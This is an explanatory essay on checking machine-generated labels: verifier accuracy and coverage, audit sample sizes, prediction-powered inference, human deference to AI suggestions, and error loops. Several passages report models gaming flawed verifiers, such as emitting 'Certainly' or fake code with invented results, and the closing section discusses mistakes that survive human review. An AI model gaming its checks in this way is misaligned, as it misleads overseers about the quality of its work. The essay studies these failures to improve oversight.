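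A check also needs to be accurate on the cases the system gets wrong. If the message sorter mislabels 500 of 10,000 messages, a verifier that accepts every label is right 95 percent of the time but finds none of the errors. Averages can hide the same problem on a smaller scale. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models that learned to program from imperfect automatic tests. On average, the gap in performance stayed within the preset margin, but close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand.

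Coverage means that the check reaches every kind of item the system will handle. A verifier that knows only city deliveries may reject correct rural ones as implausible, and the model then trains on few rural deliveries. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of a model whose verifier has seen only part of the data. One term of the bound is the model's error on the accepted data, which good training can make negligible. Another grows with the distance between the accepted data and the full range of real data, and a test on the accepted data won't reveal it.

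The fourth condition is that the checker can change labels. The people who reviewed NELL's rules, for example, had no power over the phrases that led to the cookie error. A verifier that can only accept or reject answers is also limited. In the eigenvalue experiment, all 50 proposed answers were wrong for about 40 percent of matrices, so even a perfect verifier could only have rejected them. An auditor who can supply the right answer could correct those cases too.

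The last condition is that the check keeps working when a model is trained to pass it. A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to exploit the check's mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analysed reinforcement learning with a verifier that makes random mistakes. Its theory predicts that as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, training improves the model, and more mistakes only slow the improvement. But a model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, which it can't do with random ones.

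In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, and built specific flaws into the verifier. Random mistakes only delayed learning, in line with the theory. Rejecting correct answers also mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

Wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to include it, and its accuracy levelled off lower than with a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model began to write imitation computer code followed by an invented result.

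The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage. One version accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. Another accepted them on only one side. It made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, especially for one of the models. Like the manager who rejects only slow deliveries, the one-sided verifier pushes the model in one direction.

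Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where accuracy had levelled off too early, using the perfect verifier in one training step out of ten mostly solved the problem. Where accuracy had collapsed, this slowed the decline only slightly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that fooled the flawed verifier and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

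## How much human inspection is needed, and where to look

Egashira and colleagues needed frequent checks by a perfect verifier to limit the damage from a flawed one. If a person has to do these checks, that is a lot of work, so companies usually check only an audit sample, meaning the machine-labelled items that they choose for an external check. How large the sample should be, and how to choose it, depends on its purpose. An inspection can detect that something is wrong, estimate how much is wrong, or correct the wrong labels. A sample of 300 can be plenty for detection and still leave almost all of the wrong labels in place. (All of the calculations assume inspectors who are always right, which is generous.)

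### Detecting an error

Suppose a share e of the company's labels are wrong, and an employee checks n of them at random. Each label is right with probability 1 − e, so all n are right with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n

If 1 percent of labels are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. So a person who checks 300 labels and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, if a fraction e of the labels are wrong, it takes about 3/e checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error.

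| Share of labels that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

The total number of labels hardly matters. A random 300 are about as informative for 10 million labels as for 10,000.

Random checks can also find collective errors, which no analysis of agreement can reliably do. The 300 messages that say "Great job with my delivery, as always" make up 3 percent of the company's 10,000, so a random sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If those customers were being sarcastic, the sample could reveal the error even though all three classifiers agree on these messages, because random selection ignores the classifiers' answers and confidence.

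Human inspection can easily miss rare errors. An error that affects one message in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks to find, and it could be serious if, say, those messages report injuries. Targeted inspection can find such an error with far fewer checks, but only if someone already suspects where it is. If the company suspects a problem with injury reports, it can check only messages that mention injuries. If the classifier gets half of those wrong, five checks have a 97 percent chance of finding an error.

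### Estimating a total

The accuracy figures for NELL came from samples of only 100 beliefs, so they had margins of error of 6 to 10 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get a precise estimate with fewer human checks by combining a few human labels with many machine labels.

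Suppose the company wants to know what share of a year's messages are complaints. The classifier marks 30 percent of 100,000 messages as complaints. Employees then label another 500 messages from the same year, which the company picks at random. They find that 26 percent are complaints, while the classifier marks 32 percent of the same 500. The classifier's figure is 6 points too high on these messages, so the company subtracts 6 points from its figure for the whole year:

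30 − (32 − 26) = 24 percent

The employees' labels alone would have given an estimate of 26 percent. But the classifier marked 32 percent of this sample as complaints, compared with 30 percent for the whole year, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many. The corrected estimate adjusts for this.

The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the classifier's errors / 500 + variance of its labels / 100,000)

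where an error counts as +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed complaint and 0 if the label is right. If the classifier raised 40 false alarms and missed 10 complaints among the 500 messages, the margin is 2.7 points, so the estimate is between 21.3 and 26.7 percent. With human labels alone the margin would be 3.8 points, and reducing it to 2.7 would take nearly 1,000 labels.

A less accurate classifier can make the estimate worse. With 90 false alarms and 60 missed complaints, the classifier's figure is still 6 points too high, but the margin grows to 4.8 points, which is wider than the company would get from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the machine labels by a number λ, both in the full set and in the correction. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The method uses the data to choose the λ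 that gives the smallest margin.

| Method | Classifier wrong on 50 of 500 | Classifier wrong on 150 of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 26.0% ± 3.8 | 26.0% ± 3.8 |
| Original correction (λ = 1) | 24.0% ± 2.7 | 24.0% ± 4.8 |
| Correction with the best λ | 24.6% ± 2.5 | 25.5% ± 3.7 |

None of these methods corrects the individual labels. In the better of the two cases, about 8,000 of the 100,000 messages are false alarms and 2,000 are missed complaints. The correction gives the company a good estimate of the total, but those 10,000 labels are still wrong, and a classifier trained on them will learn from the same mistakes.

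The method makes no assumptions about how the classifier works or what kinds of mistakes it makes. Its basic form does require that the checked messages be a random sample of the same population and that the classifier has not trained on them, which rules out the employee's original 100 messages. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers the case where the same few labels have to both train the classifier and correct its estimate. It trains several models, each on all but one part of the labelled data, and measures each model's bias on the part it didn't train on. This consistently gave more precise results than setting some labels aside for the correction.

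Survey statisticians have long used the basic formula, which they call the difference estimator. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested it on a newer problem, comparing the quality of two translation systems. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 translations with human scores and 800 with only automatic scores. The 95 percent intervals based on one language model's scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Intervals corrected with the difference estimator contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

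Gao and colleagues also show that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 81 percent of the labels, but a correlation of 0.5 saves only 25 percent. They warn that with few human labels, the usual significance test can give false positives more often than it should.

### Choosing which labels to correct

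Correcting labels takes the most human effort, because someone has to look at every wrong label. If 10,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, checking 500 at random will correct about 50 of them. A company that wants to improve its training data therefore has to choose which labels to check, and some corrections help more than others.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this choice for language models that learn from majority votes. They first trained three Qwen3 models on the DAPO problems without any true answers. All three improved and then quickly got worse, like the models in He and colleagues' runs, and the votes were already becoming less accurate before the sharp drop. When the researchers left out every problem on which the vote was wrong, performance stayed stable. This is not a practical remedy, since it requires the true answer to every problem,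 but it is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the collapse. (Wilson and colleagues, who found that wrong votes did little harm, studied much shorter runs.)

The researchers then measured how much a true answer would change what the model learns from a problem. In each step the model gives eight answers to a problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. The training method converts these rewards into advantages:

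advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The corrective advantage gap is the distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) between the eight advantages computed using the majority vote as the label and the eight computed using the true answer.

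In one of the paper's examples, six of eight responses answer 3, 4, 10, 6, 4 and 3, and the other two give no answer. The vote selects 3, which ties with 4, but the true answer is 6. Under the vote, the two responses that answered 3 get an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58. Under the true answer, the single 6 gets 2.65 and the rest get −0.38. The gap between the two sets of advantages is 4.41. The table gives the gap for other cases, calculated from the same formula.

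| Answers that match the wrong vote | Correct answers | Other wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gap of 5.66 is the largest possible, and at that value training on the vote has exactly the opposite effect to training on the true answer. This can happen when the vote is almost unanimous, as in the first row. Choosing the problems with the most divided votes would favour the third row over the first, although the first has the larger gap.

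The last row, where all eight answers agree on the same mistake, is more worrying. The gap is zero because this training method learns nothing from eight equal rewards, whether they are all 1 or all 0, so the measure gives no reason to look up the true answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve the next update, but anyone who wants correct labels would want to find these errors.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers built a system called CARE to predict the gap instead. CARE uses two small classifiers, whose inputs are the model's internal activity, the lengths of its answers and how the votes are split. One estimates the probability that the vote is right. The other estimates how many of the answers outside the majority are correct, which is enough to calculate the expected gap if the vote is wrong. For the two larger models, CARE handles a batch of 64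 problems as follows.

1. It keeps the votes on the 16 problems where the vote is most likely to be right, and gives less weight to the less certain ones.
2. Among the other 48, it requests true answers to the 13 or so with the largest expected gaps.
3. It drops the remaining 35 from this update.
4. It uses the new true answers to train both classifiers further.

Providing true answers to 20 percent of the problems requires about 3,500 answers per pass through the data. In the experiment these answers came with the data set, but in practice people might have to work them out. The table shows the average score on six sets of competition problems.

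| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers, most divided votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true answers, largest actual gaps | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true answers, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

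Adding true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, and choosing the problems with the most divided votes was no better. For all three models, CARE closed more than half of the gap between using votes alone and using all the true answers. The differences were much larger on logic puzzles, where the 8B model scored 9.4 percent with votes alone, 10.5 with random true answers, 91.0 with CARE and 92.7 with all the true answers.

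CARE beat even the method that chose problems by their actual gaps, so good selection can't be the whole explanation. That method and the random one kept the votes on all the other problems, including the wrong ones, while CARE dropped most of them. The competing methods consistently scored higher when trained only on problems with true answers, though CARE still beat most of them. Selection matters too, since CARE did worse when it picked its 20 percent at random from the problems with doubtful votes. But the easiest lesson to apply from this study may be to discard pseudo-labels that are probably wrong.

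A larger budget helped further. With true answers to 40 percent of the problems, the smallest model matched the results of full labelling. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and a program could check the answers to every task, so it is unclear how well CARE would work on something like customer complaints.

After a short warm-up period, CARE never requests true answers for the votes it rates most reliable. If its first classifier learns to rate a certain kind of wrong vote as highly reliable, no later true answer will directly correct that error.

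### Uncertain items or random ones

The same problem affects any method that sends people the items labeled with the lowest confidence. Suppose 600 of the message sorter's 10,000 labels are wrong. 400 of the errors are among the 1,000 messages with the lowest confidence, and the other 200 are thank-you notes that the sorter labels, with high confidence, as complaints. The company can check 1,000 messages.

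| Messages checked | Low-confidence errors corrected | Confident errors corrected | Chance of finding any confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 with the lowest confidence | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 at random from all messages | about 40 | about 20 | almost 100% |
| 800 from the low-confidence group, 200 at random from the rest | about 320 | about 4 | 99% |

Checking only low-confidence messages corrects the most labels, but it would never reveal the problem with thank-you notes. This is especially dangerous in a self-labelling loop, because every round moves entrenched errors further from the messages people check. Random checks find both kinds of error but correct only a tenth of them.

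Although the mixed sample yields 80 fewer corrections, it is almost certain to reveal the other problem. Correcting four wrong thank-you notes is only a small improvement, but an employee who notices what they have in common can search for the rest and correct most of the 200 errors with a few hundred more checks.

The company can also use the mixed sample to estimate the total number of errors, if it accounts for how likely it was to check each message. It checked 80 percent of the low-confidence group and one in 45 of the confident group, so each error found counts as 1.25 errors in the first group and 45 in the second. If employees find 320 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, the estimate is 320 × 1.25 + 4 × 45 = 580, close to the true 600. Without these weights, the company might assume that the sample's 32 percent error rate applied to all its messages. The estimate for the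 confident group is imprecise, with a margin of about 180 errors either way, because it rests on only four errors.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to several machine labellers with different costs. The method chooses which labellers to use for each item, then requests human labels more often where the machine labels leave more uncertainty. Weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, provided every item has some chance of a human check. A policy of checking only the lowest-confidence items does not meet this condition.

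### Sending flagged items to people

A better flag than low confidence would reduce the conflict between the two approaches. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) ranked images by how strongly a model's prediction contradicted the recorded label. They moved ambiguous images down the list because those take several people to settle. On a set of chest X-rays, a basic version of the ranking brought the labels to 90 percent correct with a third of the checks that random selection needed. At best, the ranking was about four times as efficient as random checks.

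Those labels came from outside the model, so the model's predictions could differ from them. The formula that Bernhardt and colleagues use gives a label a high score when the model confidently predicts a different one. A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, so it never scores above zero, however wrong it is. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a model trained on noisy labels may fail to detect wrong ones and may even add more.

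A model that did not train on the labels can be better at choosing which ones humans should check. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, had GPT-4o label six datasets of images, texts and questions about medical images. GPT-4o then reviewed each label and estimated the probability that it was wrong, and humans relabeled the items with the highest estimates. The researchers trained smaller models on the resulting labels. Models trained on the machine labels alone were 2.9 to 10.2 percentage points less accurate than models trained on human labels. When humans reviewed 10 to 34 percent of the items, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 3.3 points.

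People reviewed a share of each data set equal to GPT-4o's error rate on it. For example, GPT-4o mislabelled 11.5 percent of one set of photographs, so people reviewed 11.5 percent of that set. A company with new data would not know GPT-4o's error rate on it and would need to estimate the rate from a random sample. GPT-4o was competitive at reviewing its own labels, but a different model usually did better.

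Lin and colleagues also weighted the reviewed items in training, as in the estimate of 580 errors. When the chance of review was proportional to the estimated probability of error, a model trained on car photographs was only 11.5 percent accurate, compared with 87.9 percent for training on human labels. Some reviewed items had had such a small chance of selection that their weights were enormous, and a few of them dominated the training. Having people review everything above a certain level of suspicion and nothing below it gave 86.0 percent, but this leaves every error below the cutoff in place. For the message sorter, these results suggest training on the corrected labels without large weights, and applying the weights to the same checks only when estimating how many errors remain.

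Careful selection doesn't always add much. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. Their system sends some of the judge's uncertain verdicts to people and uses the results to adjust how much it relies on similar verdicts. On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, it raised GPT-5.4's agreement with human judges from 63.9 to 67.2 percent with about 101 human checks. Four standard methods, each using 590 checks, lowered agreement.

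Using another judge, the researchers compared their method of choosing checks with random selection. Agreement rose by 3.3 points with their method and by 2.8 with random selection. Without the part of the system that learns how to compare verdicts, random selection did better, raising agreement by 2.6 points compared with 1.2 for their method. Without the part that spreads human verdicts to similar cases, agreement fell by 10 points or more with either method. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the system used the human verdicts, and little from the choice of checks.

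### Audits that change course

Inspectors rarely choose their sample in advance. An employee who finds two wrong thank-you notes will check more notes and stop once the problem seems clear. This is sensible, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests, which assume a plan that doesn't depend on the results. Someone who repeats such a test after every check and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one even if there is no problem.

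Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the usual test with a series of bets. Suppose the company claims that the sorter is at least 90 percent accurate on every group that makes up 5 percent or more of its messages. The auditor starts with 1 dollar and bets that accuracy in some group is only 70 percent. Before each check, the auditor chooses a group and draws a random message from it. The auditor's money is then multiplied by

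- 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78 if the label is right
- 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 if the label is wrong

If accuracy is exactly 90 percent, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. When the company's claim is true, the auditor therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, whichever groups they choose and whenever they stop. Six errors in 20 checks bring the total to about 21.6 dollars, enough to reject the claim at the usual 5 percent level.

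This method was tested on a language model that extracted information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across the 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate its checks on those with low accuracy. It needed fewer checks than fixed sampling plans to show that accuracy in some group was below 83 percent. In simulations with science questions, an auditor given the problem's location from the start needed only about 15 to 25 checks.

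This kind of audit is meant to detect problems. Because the auditor deliberately looks for trouble, the error rate in the sample is not an estimate of the overall error rate. Passing the audit is also weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues include a second test for declaring that the auditor has failed to find a problem, but in the simulations, weak auditors often passed models with a serious flaw. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually have found any flaw that existed. Even then, the claim covers only groups above the minimum size. A minimum of 5 percent would exclude the company's 300 sarcastic delivery messages, which make up 3 percent.

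## When human inspectors miss or adopt the system's errors

Finding no errors in 300 of the message sorter's labels is reassuring only if the employee who checks them never misses an error. An employee who catches a third of the errors would have to check about 900 labels for the same assurance, and one who shares the sorter's mistake about thank-you notes won't find it however many labels they check.

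Inspectors can fail in four ways:

- They make random slips, such as clicking the wrong button. Other inspectors usually slip on different messages. If three inspectors each slip on 10 percent of messages, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent.
- They make systematic errors. If most readers take a sarcastic "Great job" literally, more readers won't help.
- They defer to a suggested label. An employee who would have recognised a thank-you note accepts "complaint" because that label is already on the screen.
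- They can't judge the task. An employee who doesn't read Polish can't check Polish messages, however careful they are.

Deference is especially harmful in a self-labelling loop because the check is then no longer external.

### How often human labels are wrong

Researchers usually treat the human labels in a test set as the truth. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used sets of images, text and sound. They used a model to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item to five paid online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. For the two largest sets, they checked only a sample of the flagged items.

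On average, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the labels the model flagged as errors. At least 3.3 percent of all labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15 percent for the handwritten digits in MNIST to about 10 percent for a collection of quick sketches. About 6 percent were wrong in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the model didn't flag. Most of the errors were systematic. The workers' verdicts also contained systematic errors, and in a few cases all five workers agreed on a wrong correction.

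Language models can now flag labels that may be wrong. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four data sets in which people had judged whether one text was factually consistent with another. A group of four language models disagreed with 17.5 to 39.4 percent of the original labels, depending on the data set. Two experts then relabelled the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' label. They found that the original label was wrong in 6.2 to 21.2 percent of all the examples. The task was not easy for the experts, who agreed with each other on 76 percent of the disputed examples at first and on 93 percent after discussing them.

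After the corrections, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on other examples from the same data sets, fell from second to eighth. DeBERTa-v3 had probably learned some of the errors in those data sets.

However, the experts looked only at disputed labels. There were two possible labels, so every correction replaced the original label with the language models' label, and their combined score could only go up. Any error that the models shared with the original annotators went uncorrected. The true error rates are therefore probably higher than reported, and the models' corrected scores are probably too high.

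### When the audited system corrects the auditor

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduced a procedure in which an AI system that checks individual claims in long, AI-written research reports can challenge the human labels used to test it. Specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, mostly real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. The specialists knew there would be hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

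Working alone, the specialists got only 60.8 percent of the hidden tests right. About four in five of the claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80 percent. Many of the specialists' mistakes must therefore have come from accepting false claims.

The procedure, called "audit-then-score", then works as follows.

1. An AI agent checks the same claims.
2. Where it disagrees with the label on file, it has to submit evidence.
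3. A specialist compares this with the existing justification and changes the label only if the new evidence is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the updated labels.

Over three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 percent. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what happened in the first round.

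| Specialist at first | Agent | Share of hidden tests | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 28% | 80% |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | 83% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 0% |

The specialists usually accepted good corrections and rejected bad ones, so they did not simply defer to the agent. But they corrected none of the claims that both they and the agent had got wrong. The procedure reviews only disagreements, so it misses shared errors, as Nahum and colleagues' check does. Part of the improvement may also have come from looking at the same claims again.

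The three rounds of disputes took only about 34 percent of the specialists' time, and the initial labelling took the rest. Reviewing a random quarter of the disputes saved time, but left accuracy at 76.2 percent after the third round.

The specialists still make the final check, but the system they are checking now selects the evidence they judge. Huang and colleagues warn that the labels could drift towards the agents' style of reasoning. They plan a new expert review whenever changes have affected more than 5 percent of the verdicts.

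### Seeing the model's answer first

The specialists in that study answered alone before they saw the agent's verdicts. Many companies instead show people the model's label from the start and ask them to correct it, which seems faster.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, the workers labelled 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote. One group worked unaided, while other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three formats.

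| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, using people's labels as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |

An F1 score accounts for both missed labels and wrongly added ones, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels stayed the same throughout, so its score rose only because people's answers had moved towards them. This shift could also mislead someone studying the conversations. The unaided group found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while a group that saw suggestions found it in 19.

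People followed the suggestions just as readily when a note said they came from AI. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident than unaided workers but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54, although some of that time went on an extra question about whether the suggestions had helped. Many of the quotes had no single right answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. But the results do show that once people have seen a model's answers, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

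In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves and put errors into some of them. People caught 82 percent of the errors in which digits were wrong and about 77 percent of those in which the figure came from the wrong table cell, but only 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

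Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so we can't tell how many errors people missed because they deferred to it. Some people clearly couldn't judge the task. One suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowing a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions, and only 21 percent of people accepted it.

Some obvious remedies did little. A bonus for the most accurate 10 percent had no clear effect. Nor did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start, which might have made them more wary. When people had to enter the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors.

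A model's suggestions sometimes have little influence on the labels people choose. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a small test in which two people labelled the emotions in short texts. Hiding the model's labels only slightly reduced their agreement with the model, but made the work take about 50 percent longer.

If a person records an answer before seeing the model's label, the label can't have influenced that answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project in which annotators answer first and see the model's answers afterwards. Seeing the model's answers helped them catch things they had missed, for instance that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian. A company that does this should keep both the original and revised answers, because annotators may have deferred to the model when revising.

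Blind labelling doesn't prevent slips, systematic errors or mistakes on tasks that are too hard. It also may not be blind, since a "human" label may come from a model: Nahum and colleagues note that online workers increasingly use language models to do their tasks.

### How deference closes the loop

In hospitals, the people who use a model's advice also create the records that later versions may learn from. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when an imperfect model changes doctors' decisions, it also changes the future data. Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), warns that updating a model in use can amplify its errors.

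Suppose a model mistakes some cases of pneumonia for heart failure. If a doctor accepts the suggestion, the record says "heart failure", and the next version of the model trains on it. A simple calculation shows how much the doctors' deference matters:

next error rate = d × current error rate + (1 − d) × h + a

If doctors record the model's answer without judging for themselves in a share d of cases, their own error rate is h, and each retraining adds error a, the model's error rate eventually settles at h + a/(1 − d). With h at 5 percent and a at 2 percent, it settles at 7 percent when d is 0, 15 percent when d is 0.8 and 25 percent when d is 0.9. If doctors always record the model's answer, the error rate rises by 2 percentage points with every retraining. The formula simply adds errors, which overstates the total when there are many. When d is 0.9, the model matches at least 90 percent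 of the records, so a test against those records would make it look accurate.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests leaving out outcomes that the model may have influenced. This removes labels that may be the model's own, but the remaining patients may differ from those left out.

Software can also favor a model's label when the human annotators don't. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, by Liao, Kar and Fidler, studies a system that combines a model's predictions with human votes. The system extends Dawid and Skene's method, so it also estimates each person's reliability. The model then trains on the combined labels.

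Suppose the message sorter gives a thank-you note a 95 percent chance of being a complaint. An employee votes that it isn't one, and the system rates that employee as 90 percent accurate. The vote lowers the odds of a complaint from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, or 68 percent, so the system keeps the wrong label. It then counts the employee's correct vote as a mistake and lowers the employee's rating. At a rating of 80 percent, the same vote would leave the probability of a complaint at 83 percent. The sorter also trains on the wrong label and becomes more confident in it, which makes it harder for later votes to correct the error.

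Liao and colleagues found that this feedback could make the labels less accurate as people added more votes, and that pseudo-labels made the problem worse. Two changes largely prevented it. The system stopped recalculating labels and ratings once further rounds made little difference. It also kept the old model unless the new one did better on a small set of images with reliable labels, supplied by the person who ordered the work. This second change is an external check, but the set had ten images per class, which also served as examples for the annotators, and a set that small won't reveal rare errors.

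With these safeguards, the system labelled about 126,000 photographs with 80 percent accuracy using 0.35 human votes per photograph, less than a sixth as many as voting without a model required. Most of the votes came from simulated people, whose mistakes the researchers modelled on answers from 67 real ones. Earlier simulations made the results look too good because they were based on the assumption that people confuse all classes equally often. Real people confuse particular classes with each other, and on photographs of dog breeds they were right only 43 percent of the time.

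### Comparing answers instead of writing them

Unreliable people can still improve training data if their task is easier than producing the right answer. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies language models that first learn from example answers, some of them wrong. Usually, people then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the kind of answer they prefer. Iterative label refinement instead uses the comparisons to correct the examples.

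1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the other half, since it would tend to repeat errors from its own half.
3. Ask a person whether the new answer or the existing one is better.
4. Replace existing answers where the person prefers the new one, up to a limit, such as 15 percent of the data per round.
5. Train a fresh model on all the updated data, then start again.

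In most of the experiments, small language models stood in for unreliable people. Refinement beat DPO in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database code and following instructions safely, and DPO brought little or no improvement. The researchers then hired people and gave them one or two minutes to write each answer and at most one minute for each comparison. One person described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another person chose the model's correct explanation to replace it. Over two rounds, refinement kept improving the model, while the best DPO runs levelled off.

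DPO penalizes the model for moving away from the earlier model, much like the KL penalty in majority-vote training. When the comparisons are unreliable, a weak penalty lets the model learn the comparers' mistakes, but a strong one keeps it from unlearning the errors it picked up from its original examples. Refinement avoids this dilemma because it trains a fresh model each round. When both the examples and the comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

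People can make the data worse even if they choose the better answer more than half the time, although Ye and colleagues argue that this is enough for the data to improve. Suppose people choose correctly 60 percent of the time among examples where exactly one of the two answers is right. If nothing limits the replacements, 60 percent of these examples will be right afterwards. This is an improvement if 40 percent of the existing answers were right, but it does harm if 70 percent were. People may therefore have to choose correctly more often as the data get better.

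The comparisons were still necessary. When the researchers replaced examples with the models' answers without asking anyone, performance got worse.

### The mistakes that survive review

People can reject only the errors they recognise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training a system to win human approval therefore leaves the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Their paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but the reasoning applies more widely.

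Suppose a system makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers have a 90 percent chance of catching each obvious mistake but only a 10 percent chance of catching each subtle one. If training removes every mistake the reviewers catch, 8 obvious mistakes and 18 subtle ones will remain on average.

| Round | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Mistakes caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
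| 0 | 80 | 20 | 74 | 74% |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 9 | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 14% |

The system's mistakes fall from 100 to 17, but the number that reviewers find falls from 74 to 2, so the improvement looks much larger than it is. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but they now miss most of the remaining mistakes. Training can also teach a system new mistakes that pass review. For example, Egashira and colleagues' models learned to exploit a flawed verifier.

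Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why human reviewers may miss errors. AI systems can make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. The systems can also produce work faster than people can read it carefully, and some of their arguments may become too hard for people to follow. Extra reviewers may not help much if they have the same biases.

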